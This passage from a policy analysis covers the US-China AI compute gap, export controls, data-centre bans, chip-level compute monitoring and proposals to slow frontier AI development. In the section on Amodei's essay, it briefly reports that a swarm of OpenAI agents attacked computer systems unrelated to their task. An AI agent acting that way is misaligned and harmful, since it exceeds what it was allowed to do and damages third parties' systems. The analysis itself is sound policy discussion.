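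Production ratios are much larger. Epoch AI puts the ratio of Nvidia's production to Huawei's at about 25 to 1 for 2026. David Feith, in a paper published by the Hudson Institute, compares 6.89 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's B300 with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1.

| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, end of 2025 | Number of chips, regardless of speed | 3 to 1 |
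| Rhodium Group, 2027, if leaks continue | Compute in the United States and compute available to Chinese firms | 6 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, since 2022 | Compute located in each country | 7 to 1 |
| IFP, national | Each country's compute | 8 to 1 |
| IFP, developers | Compute of the top five developers | 10 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Computing power of the chips Nvidia and Huawei make | 25 to 1 |

The production ratio is larger than the others partly because China's existing stock includes years of legal Nvidia purchases, and partly because Nvidia sells to the whole world. It roughly indicates where the gap would head if China had to rely entirely on its own chips. If Chinese factories improve as quickly as they do in Rhodium's strong case, the gap would never grow that large.

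CSIS argued that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one developer to match the Americans. It thought China could already build clusters as large as xAI's in Memphis, which then had about 100,000 GPUs. China has since built a cluster of roughly that size at the Ulanqab campus, which ByteDance may be using, but xAI's Colossus 2 now has about 12 times as much compute. CSIS also warned that China might hide large clusters, for example at aluminium smelters, where their electricity use would attract little attention.

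### How many months Chinese models trail

The gap between American and Chinese AI models is much smaller than the gap in compute. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), another Rhodium study, rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing but only level with China in AI models. Test results show a modest American lead. According to Epoch AI, every model that has set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

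The US government's estimate is similar. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity, software and mathematics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives each model a single ability score, estimated from the tasks it solved, much as the Epoch index does. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek scored 800, and the best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

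CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was eight months behind, with abilities close to those of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied a lag of only two months. Much of the difference between the two estimates came from tests that developers are less able to prepare for. DeepSeek scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on a public set of science questions, but only 44% to 78% on a private programming test. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more convincing than DeepSeek's.

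After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, some claimed that the lag had disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, where users compare models' answers, and cost 40% less. But Anthropic had released a stronger model, Fable 5, in June, and users' preferences are a poor measure of how well a model handles long technical tasks.

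Kimi K3 did much worse in cybersecurity. British and American testers assessed it together that month. One of their tests measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

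More recent estimates of the lag in general ability are mostly shorter than CAISI's eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, and a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the same figure for Chinese open-weight models. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Moonshot's latest model matched one closed American model within 93 days but still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

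Analysts disagree about the lag partly because they measure it differently. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that an analyst can count from the American model just above the Chinese score, from the one just below it, or from a smooth line through all the American results. The choice of method can change the estimate by months. In Epoch's figures, for example, open-weight models trail by four months in release dates and eight points in ability, but at the recent pace of 14 points a year, American developers would take nearly seven months to gain eight points.

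Most of this evidence is consistent with a lag of four to eight months. The lag seems more likely to be closer to eight months for cybersecurity and other long tasks that Chinese developers cannot easily practise.

### How Chinese developers keep up with less compute

If chips and algorithms together produce thirtyfold growth a year, the delay formula converts a 7 to 1 gap into a lag of just under seven months, which matches Epoch's average. But Chinese developers also have weaker software and fewer chips in their largest clusters, which should lengthen the lag, so something must be helping them offset these disadvantages.

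One advantage is that a single training run needs only a small share of a country's chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect an entire AI industry more than they affect individual training runs. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 30,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. That would be roughly 2% of China's stock if China held a tenth of the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's first worldwide count. A leading developer can get that many chips even in a country with a severe shortage.

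This advantage should shrink. If the compute for a frontier run keeps growing fivefold a year while China's stock grows threefold, the share of that stock needed for one run will rise from 2% to about 15% in four years. CSIS expects a frontier run to need millions of GPUs by 2030, when collecting chips from several sources would no longer be enough.

Chinese developers have also become good at saving compute. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters (its learned numbers) but uses only 37 billion for each token. A small part of the model selects which groups of parameters to use, so the developer gets much of the benefit of a very large model with a fraction of the arithmetic. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and to synthetic data (training text that AI models write).

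More efficient methods narrow China's lag only if American developers don't have them too. DeepSeek publishes many of its techniques, so American developers, who publish less, can use them on ten times as many chips. Within China, however, open publication saves a lot of compute, because Moonshot does not have to repeat experiments that DeepSeek has already run.

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, saves more. The developer sends the stronger model many problems, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids much of the trial and error by which the stronger model learned to solve the problems. A million worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each would cost $45,000 at the price of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, and $450,000 at ten times that price. The developer still has to train its own model, and it can't copy an American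 model until it has access to that model. Distillation therefore helps a follower stay close but does little to help it take the lead.

It is uncertain how much of China's progress depends on distillation. The technology blog Interconnected objects that the accusations initially concerned three laboratories, while American politicians spoke as though all of China were doing it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish between capabilities that come from Chinese chips, talent and data and those that depend on the United States. The second kind comes from sources such as smuggled chips, distillation, training exercises bought from American suppliers, espionage and the use of American models for research. They pay particular attention to distillation because it may matter a great deal and American companies can act against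 it, for instance by hiding their models' intermediate reasoning or blocking accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests.

The last part of the explanation is rented chips, which counts of chips in China miss. If Rhodium is right that strict enforcement would halve Chinese compute in 2027, the formula gives a lag of nearly nine months instead of a little over six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months, as an upper limit, but cites a crackdown on distillation as well as the chip controls. The agreement is encouraging, but the formula leaves out distillation, so the lag could grow further if the crackdown works.

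### Where the shortage of compute hurts more

Test scores don't show what developers cut, such as experiments, to protect their best models. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company with ten times the compute can test ten ideas at once or one idea at ten times the scale. Testing at larger scale is important because some methods that work well in small models fail in large ones.

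A company also needs compute for every customer it serves. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. In testimony to the House select committee on China, Kyle Chan attributed the shortage to limited capital as well as export controls. He pointed out that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

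Chinese developers avoid some of the cost of serving users by releasing open-weight models, which other companies can run on chips that the developers could not buy. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American dominance in cloud computing gives these models a way to spread. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented Nvidia H200s and B200s. Releasing open-weight models helps the developers reach users more than it helps them earn income, because the data centre's owner collects most of what customers pay.

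The importance of the compute gap may depend on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. AI companies already use their models to write code and improve chip operations, and Rhodium thinks models that build their successors without human help may be near. If such models arrive suddenly, the country that can run the most AI systems as researchers could pull far ahead, and a gap of 12 to 1 in 2027 would matter much more than a gap of 17 to 1 in 2030. If the effects are gradual, China has time to build chip factories, and the 2030 figures matter more. Anthropic takes the first view and wants tighter controls now. It also competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they fell behind.

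### Do the controls speed up China's self-reliance?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues nearly the opposite. He regards self-improvement as an ordinary step in AI's development and says tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner. In his view, if Chinese developers kept using Nvidia's chips, they would keep writing software for them, and American companies would keep the revenue that pays for better chips.

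Chatham House argues that the controls rest on an outdated belief that hardware decides progress in AI, and that companies respond to a shortage by finding ways around it. Its examples are DeepSeek and Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose advanced chip surprised American officials in 2023. It also thinks the benefits of AI depend on how widely people use it, which smaller models on cheaper chips can support. It proposes adding further limits, for example on who may use powerful models through the cloud, and agreeing on them with allies.

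Rhodium Group's researchers were sceptical of the controls before they published their scenarios. Their *Silent Saboteurs* (February 2025) listed the belief that controls would hold back Chinese chip production among the "loaded assumptions" of American policy.

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance anyway. IFP argues that selling advanced chips to China would add to the country's total compute and probably do little to slow the growth of its chip industry. When H200 sales became legal, Beijing restricted the chips instead of buying them and easing up on its own industry, so it probably wouldn't abandon that industry if Washington allowed more sales. According to CSIS, Huawei also has a systematic plan to replace American components throughout its supply chain, including chip design software.

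Export controls can speed up Chinese production by sending customers to Huawei, as Huang argues. But Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so more customers would not help it much this year or next, and Nvidia sales would not have reduced its output in 2026. The effect on later years is harder to judge. Reliable demand makes it easier to pay for new factories, and American limits on memory exports have surely made the memory maker CXMT's expansion more urgent.

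Refusing Nvidia's chips also immediately and substantially reduces China's supply. If the 879,868 chips that BIS approved for China in 2026 were all H200s, their total computing power would almost exactly equal that of all the AI chips Huawei will make this year. If a similar number were refused, Huawei would have to double its output to make up for them. IFP estimates that Chinese developers with unrestricted access to H200s and similar chips could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more money, which the Chinese government might partly cover.

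Rhodium's scenarios allow a similar test for 2030. If Huang is completely right, strict enforcement leads to strong Chinese production and the rental deal leads to weak production. The gap is then 5 to 1 under both policies. To cancel out its own effect, strict enforcement would have to more than triple the compute from Chinese-made chips, from 6% of the American total to 20%. A smaller increase would leave the United States further ahead under strict enforcement than under the rental deal.

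Huang could still be right in two ways. If the gap were 5 to 1 under either policy, China would rent most of its chips under the deal but own nearly all of them under strict enforcement, in which case Washington would have lost the ability to cut off China's access to them. A Chinese industry that had tripled its output by 2030 would also be much better placed to close the gap after that.

Whether it could triple its output depends largely on chipmaking equipment. CSIS notes that the Chinese foundry SMIC surprised experts in 2022 by making 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines. It also reports that Huawei was testing an extreme-ultraviolet machine and hoped to use it for 5-nanometre chips in 2026 and for volume production in 2027. Yet Epoch AI expects SMIC's twofold disadvantage in transistor density to last until at least 2030. A chip shortage gives Chinese firms a strong incentive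 to develop lithography machines, but it doesn't ensure that they will succeed. This part of the self-reliance argument is therefore much weaker for equipment than for memory, where Chinese production is growing fast.

Export controls currently cause only a small loss of revenue. Nvidia's licensed sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to October were less than 3% of its data-centre revenue in a typical recent quarter. Chinese demand could be much larger, since the 3.4 million chips in the licence applications would have cost about $100 billion at $30,000 each. But TSMC has no spare wafers, so most chips sold to China would have come out of other customers' supply. The loss will grow if chip supply catches up with demand and Nvidia has to look for customers.

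### What faster American electricity would do to the gap

The United States could widen the gap by building faster itself instead of slowing China down. Electricity explains little of the present gap. *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), estimates that data centres used 184 to 231 billion kilowatt-hours in the United States in 2024 and 140 billion in China. The American figure is at most 1.7 times the Chinese one, far below every estimate of the compute gap except the one that counts chips without adjusting for their performance. These figures include ordinary data centres as well as those for AI, but they suggest that the gap comes mainly from the chips.

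The effect of supplying power faster also depends on the year. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), power was the most common limit on AI companies' growth in 2024 and 2025, but chip production became the tightest limit in 2026 and will probably remain so for at least another year. Faster grid connections in 2027 would therefore help mainly at sites that already have chips but lack the power to run them.

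The following table adds faster access to electricity to both of Rhodium's policies. For 2027, it assumes that better connections bring 5–10% more American compute into use. For 2030, it assumes that power has become the limit, that reforms bring every American site into service six months sooner, and that American compute is doubling every year. American compute would then be 1.41 times what it would have been without the reforms. These assumptions are generous, because they require enough chips to fill the extra sites and no increase in the compute Chinese firms can rent.

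| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental deal | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Rental deal and faster electricity | 7.4–7.7 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement and faster electricity | 12.6–13.2 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 7 to 1 |

In 2027, adding American electricity supply faster barely changes the gap, while strict enforcement of export controls nearly doubles it. In 2030, if China's chip factories do badly, enforcement still widens the gap far more than electricity does, because American chips would otherwise have made up most of China's supply. If the factories do well, the two effects are closer: faster electricity growth widens the gap from 3:1 to 4.2:1, and enforcement widens it to 5:1. Electricity still helps in that case because the extra American compute is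 valuable whether or not China can make its own chips.

Doubling the gap through electricity alone would take much more than this. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* projects that American data-centre growth will need 80 to 160 million H100-equivalents and 40 to 90 GW of new power by 2030. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top would take another 50 GW of power and another 80 million H100-equivalents. Grid reform could not supply those chips, which amount to about three and a half times Nvidia's 2026 production.

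Controls on finished chips and rentals also act sooner than grid policy does. The November rule's deadline for existing rentals is in February 2027, so strict enforcement could reduce Chinese compute that spring. A site that applies for a grid connection at the same time might not have grid power until 2029 or later, even with a faster interconnection study.

Controls on chipmaking equipment take about as long to have an effect as additions to the power grid. The lithography machines that reach Chinese factories in 2027 will help determine how strong China's chip production is in 2030, and the substations and power plants that American companies order in 2027 will help determine how many chips those companies can run by then.

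## Using chips or electricity to slow AI down

A government can slow AI by restricting either chips or power severely enough, whichever was scarcer before. To increase compute, it has to add to the scarcer one. In the earlier example of a country with 600,000 chips and enough power for 800,000, a new power station adds no compute. Cutting the power supply by a quarter has no effect either, but halving it leaves only 400,000 chips running.

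Epoch AI expects American developers to get around grid delays by buying gas turbines and paying whatever speed costs. Such workarounds help a government that is trying to speed AI up, because companies correct its mistakes, but they are the main obstacle for one that is trying to slow AI down. The choice of a method for slowing AI therefore depends on how easily companies can avoid it, what else it affects, how soon it works, whether anyone can check it and whether the government can undo it.

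### Bans and pauses on new data centres

Many American towns are already restricting data centres, often for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI. On 3 November 2026, voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). They passed 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers.

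Trenton, Ohio, changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres. A year later, about 80% of its voters backed a ban on data centres that need more than 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there, reportedly for Amazon, and sued the city nine days after the vote.

States have moved more slowly. In June, *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) reported that state bills were struggling to pass while towns and councils were succeeding. By September, Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) had named New Hampshire, Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Oklahoma as places where a temporary pause could come next. The two-month pause in Texas that autumn applied only to gas plants for data centres.

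Opposition extends well beyond the towns with building sites. Heatmap reported that 75% of Americans oppose data-centre development in their area, a finding listed by the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!. Electricity bills give even people who live far from a site a reason to object. The jump in PJM's capacity price to $269.92 per megawatt-day would add about $15 a month to the bill of a household that draws two kilowatts at peak demand, if utilities passed on the full increase. Data centres caused only part of that increase. A ban by an Ohio town does little to prevent such increases, because Ohio and Pennsylvania both belong to PJM and Ohio residents would still share the cost if Prologis built in Pennsylvania instead. People worried about bills therefore have more reason to press for state or regional limits than for a local one.

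Developers have begun to challenge local data center moratoriums in court. By August, some were calling them unconstitutional (Heatmap's *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim*, 2026). Their claims include officials exceeding their authority and violations of due process and equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. In several federal cases, developers say that cities and counties wrote the moratoriums to stop their particular projects (Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*).

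In an early ruling, a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's case partly because the developer had been inconsistent about what property right it was claiming, as Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports. The developer can file again, so the ruling doesn't settle much. Prologis has a stronger case because it holds permits and has spent heavily in reliance on them. It says Ohio courts have long protected developers in that position. If Prologis wins, cities will be able to stop only projects that have no permits yet.

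### Why a building ban is a poor brake on AI

Trenton's limit applies to every kind of data centre. It would block harmless computing, such as a 30-megawatt site for email and bank records, but allow a site just under 25 megawatts that could hold about 17,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would complete a training run of 10^26 operations, one of the largest of recent years, in just under six months.

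Bans on construction also leave existing data centres alone. That would matter less over time if compute keeps tripling every year, because eight-ninths of the compute running in two years has yet to be installed. But many of the buildings for it are already under construction. In an interview with Faster, Please!, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute predicted, with low confidence, that large clusters of Nvidia's current Blackwell chips could be enough to automate AI research and so improve frontier AI by another factor of ten. If he is right, a ban that first reduces compute in 2028 could come too late.

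Cancelled projects give a rough idea of how much capacity local opposition might remove. Those that Heatmap counted in 2026 would have totalled about 4 to 9 GW. Epoch AI's projection implies that American AI will need around 50 GW in late 2028. If all the cancelled projects would have opened by then and nobody replaces them, the loss would be 8–18% of that power. With power capacity doubling each year, that is a delay of six weeks to three and a half months.

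The actual delay should be shorter, because developers will build some of this capacity elsewhere. A company that Trenton turns away can try another town in Ohio, then Texas, then the Gulf, and its engineers can use the chips remotely from any of them. Faster, Please! predicts that the opposition will raise costs and lengthen timelines without stopping construction, which seems right for local bans. A national ban would leave only sites abroad, for which American companies need chip licences from BIS.

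A ban is simple to lift, but its effects can continue afterward. A developer that gave up its place in the grid queue may have to start again with a new study and new upgrades, which took four years in the Ohio example.

Electricity has one big advantage over export controls as a way to slow AI down. Data centres need power constantly, so cutting it can stop chips that have already been delivered. The Texas law on disconnecting large new users in grid emergencies shows how this could work, although a site with its own gas plant could keep running. Disconnecting a cloud data centre would also cut off any hospitals and banks that use it. That might be acceptable in an emergency, but it would be a very crude way to slow AI progress by 20%.

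### Why chips are easier to target

A chip rule can be far more precise than an electricity rule. The BIS limit on renting compute to Chinese companies is equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than a twentieth of the number that fits under Trenton's limit, and it doesn't count ordinary servers.

Chips also come from very few companies. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters agree to control has between six and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three. A government can deal with three companies much more easily than it can supervise construction in every county.

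Current export controls do little to slow AI worldwide, because most of the chips they block are sold to buyers elsewhere. A worldwide slowdown would require limiting chip production or imposing conditions on every large buyer, including American ones. A production limit would start to reduce deliveries within months, and no one could quickly build a second TSMC to avoid it. It would also be fairly easy to reverse if it were short enough for chipmakers to keep their expansion plans. But Taiwan would have to agree to it, and no government has proposed anything like it.

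### What nobody can check after a sale

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, examines what chip controls would need to work as permanent regulation. Ansari finds that current export controls rely on three abilities they do not provide. Officials would have to know who is using a chip after the sale and for what, detect its diversion through a third country, and stop a restricted buyer from getting the same compute by renting chips or combining weaker ones. A licence records only what the buyer promised at the time of sale, and chips can be diverted afterwards. SemiAnalysis believes that about a million H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China.

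Ansari lists 20 technical mechanisms that could help and rates how ready each is for use. The easiest rely on existing data. For billing, cloud companies record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network connections. Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when customers weren't trying to hide it. These records don't cover companies that run their own chips in their own buildings.

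Electricity use can help identify large computing sites. Utilities meter these sites, and infrared images can reveal an undeclared one by its heat. But power use alone doesn't show whether a site is training an AI model or running a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's Horinger site had a similar weakness, since Epoch could only infer which chips were inside.

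A meter on the chip would directly measure how much computation it performs. In one design, thousands of small circuits on each chip hold an allowance of operations that shrinks as the chip works. When it runs out, the chip stops until its owner gets a new licence. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. This is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and no one knows how much it would slow the chip down. H100s already contain counters that record their operations. Ansari considers these the weakest option against someone determined to cheat, because they were built for debugging and the chip's own control software can access them.

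No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years until enough chips had the meters. If chipmakers began now, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Rapid growth in compute should help somewhat, because if compute triples each year, today's unmetered chips would make up little more than 1% of the total after four years. Those chips would still be enough to train models as good as today's.

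Ansari's main finding is that an international treaty would depend most on the mechanisms that are least developed. The concentration of chip manufacturing that would make those mechanisms enforceable may also not last. He suggests aiming for chips that reveal tampering rather than chips that nobody can tamper with, which is roughly how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) protects its seals and cameras. That standard is good enough for inspectors if tampering has consequences.

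### Belfield's plan to trade chips for rules

Belfield proposes using access to chips to get countries to regulate AI. Each country would first adopt its own rules for the largest training runs. These rules would require developers to assess the risks before a run, protect the model from theft, report how they use large data centres and pass safety tests before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check that countries enforced the rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

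The agreement would start with a unique identity for every chip and a registry of owners. Random audits and records of each resale would follow, and features built into the chips would come later. Belfield describes a remote audit in which an inspector sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

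This would fix a serious flaw in present controls, which give a restricted country no way to earn access by behaving well. It would also let the agency delay a dangerous AI training run without affecting other computing. But Belfield expects it to take years or decades, and he concedes that the case for it weakens if developers learn to train across many scattered sites or find much more efficient algorithms.

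The plan also works only if countries badly want imported chips, but in 2026 China held back H200s that the United States had approved, because China wanted its own industry to grow. China might still value a reliable supply of the best chips, which no one has offered it. Its interest will fall as Huawei's production rises, so such an offer would probably be worth more now than in 2030.

### Can the United States slow down without China?

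Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used to think that slowing AI made little sense. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains why he changed his mind in September. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He believes that an extra year or two to make models safer before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, setting common limits for companies in democracies, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

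*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the same essay, Amodei asks Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling and remote access. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the American lead shrinks, and Amodei thinks it would be very dangerous for an authoritarian state to build the most powerful AI first. Controls that hold China back therefore give the Americans more time to be careful. Anthropic argued for controls before it argued for slowing down. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up.

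Amodei's position is milder than the claim people often turn it into, that the United States can slow down only if China does too. Anthropic adopted outside evaluators without waiting for anyone, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads him as saying that the American lead is already big enough to allow reasonable precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

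The stricter claim is nearly right for the year or two he wants, though. If China keeps going at full speed, American companies can give up only as much time as they lead by before it catches up. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6–12 months (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026), so giving up a year or two would use up all of it and usually more. Export controls can extend the lead only slightly. In Rhodium Group's strict enforcement scenario, the compute gap would double in 2027, which adds about two and a half months at thirtyfold growth a year.

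If the United States slowed down, China would probably slow somewhat too, because its developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to copy. This makes an American slowdown safer than the simple calculation implies, though how much safer is unknown. A two-year slowdown would still be hard to achieve without an agreement.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to use the threat of throttling to encourage a deal that slows both sides. Chip controls are an obvious way to carry out that threat, but the threat works only if Washington would ease the controls in return. Controls meant to preserve an American lead forever give China nothing to gain by signing. The Chinese policy observer Xiang Ligang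 made a similar complaint about Amodei, who wants China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the lead over it. The MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, all of which Amodei supports, would make the controls harder to trade away.

Jensen Huang opposes slowing AI in either the United States or China. He regards AI that improves itself as an ordinary step and expects export controls to make China self-reliant sooner. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Huang publicly dissented from calls to slow down two days before the September essay, which the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed on the day it came out. Others, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, object only to the American slowdown. Leavy shares President Trump's view of AI as a race to be won. Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests.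 Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that Anthropic competes with China's open models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead allows. The group favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If the talks failed, it would have research resume as slowly as possible without losing, while also trying to slow China down.

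### Why a six-week delay gains only two or three days

Anthropic has now tried slowing down on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The delay is at least six weeks, which Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls very substantial in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

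The estimate is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks testing better methods with help from its current models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The company therefore loses only the extra help that the new model would have given them in those weeks. If the new model would have made research 7% faster, going without it for 42 days sets research back by 42 × 0.07 ≈ 3 days. This calculation is far simpler than the group's model, but it shows why the loss can be a few days rather than six weeks.

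A delay has more effect if it applies to every new model. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would arrive with such waits. Their figures are not an independent check on Lifland's, which come from the same model.

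| Policy | What it delays | Delay | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
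| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Even the longest of these delays is much shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for. During each delay, researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

A late grid connection holds up one site, but the company goes on doing research with all its other chips, as it does when a training run is late. Lifland would prefer to cap the total compute that companies may use for AI research, a limit they could not get around by switching to other research while they wait. To enforce a cap, a government would have to know which chips companies were using for research and which they were using to serve customers. Evaluators inside a willing American company could find that out from its records, but nobody could yet verify it in a Chinese data centre.
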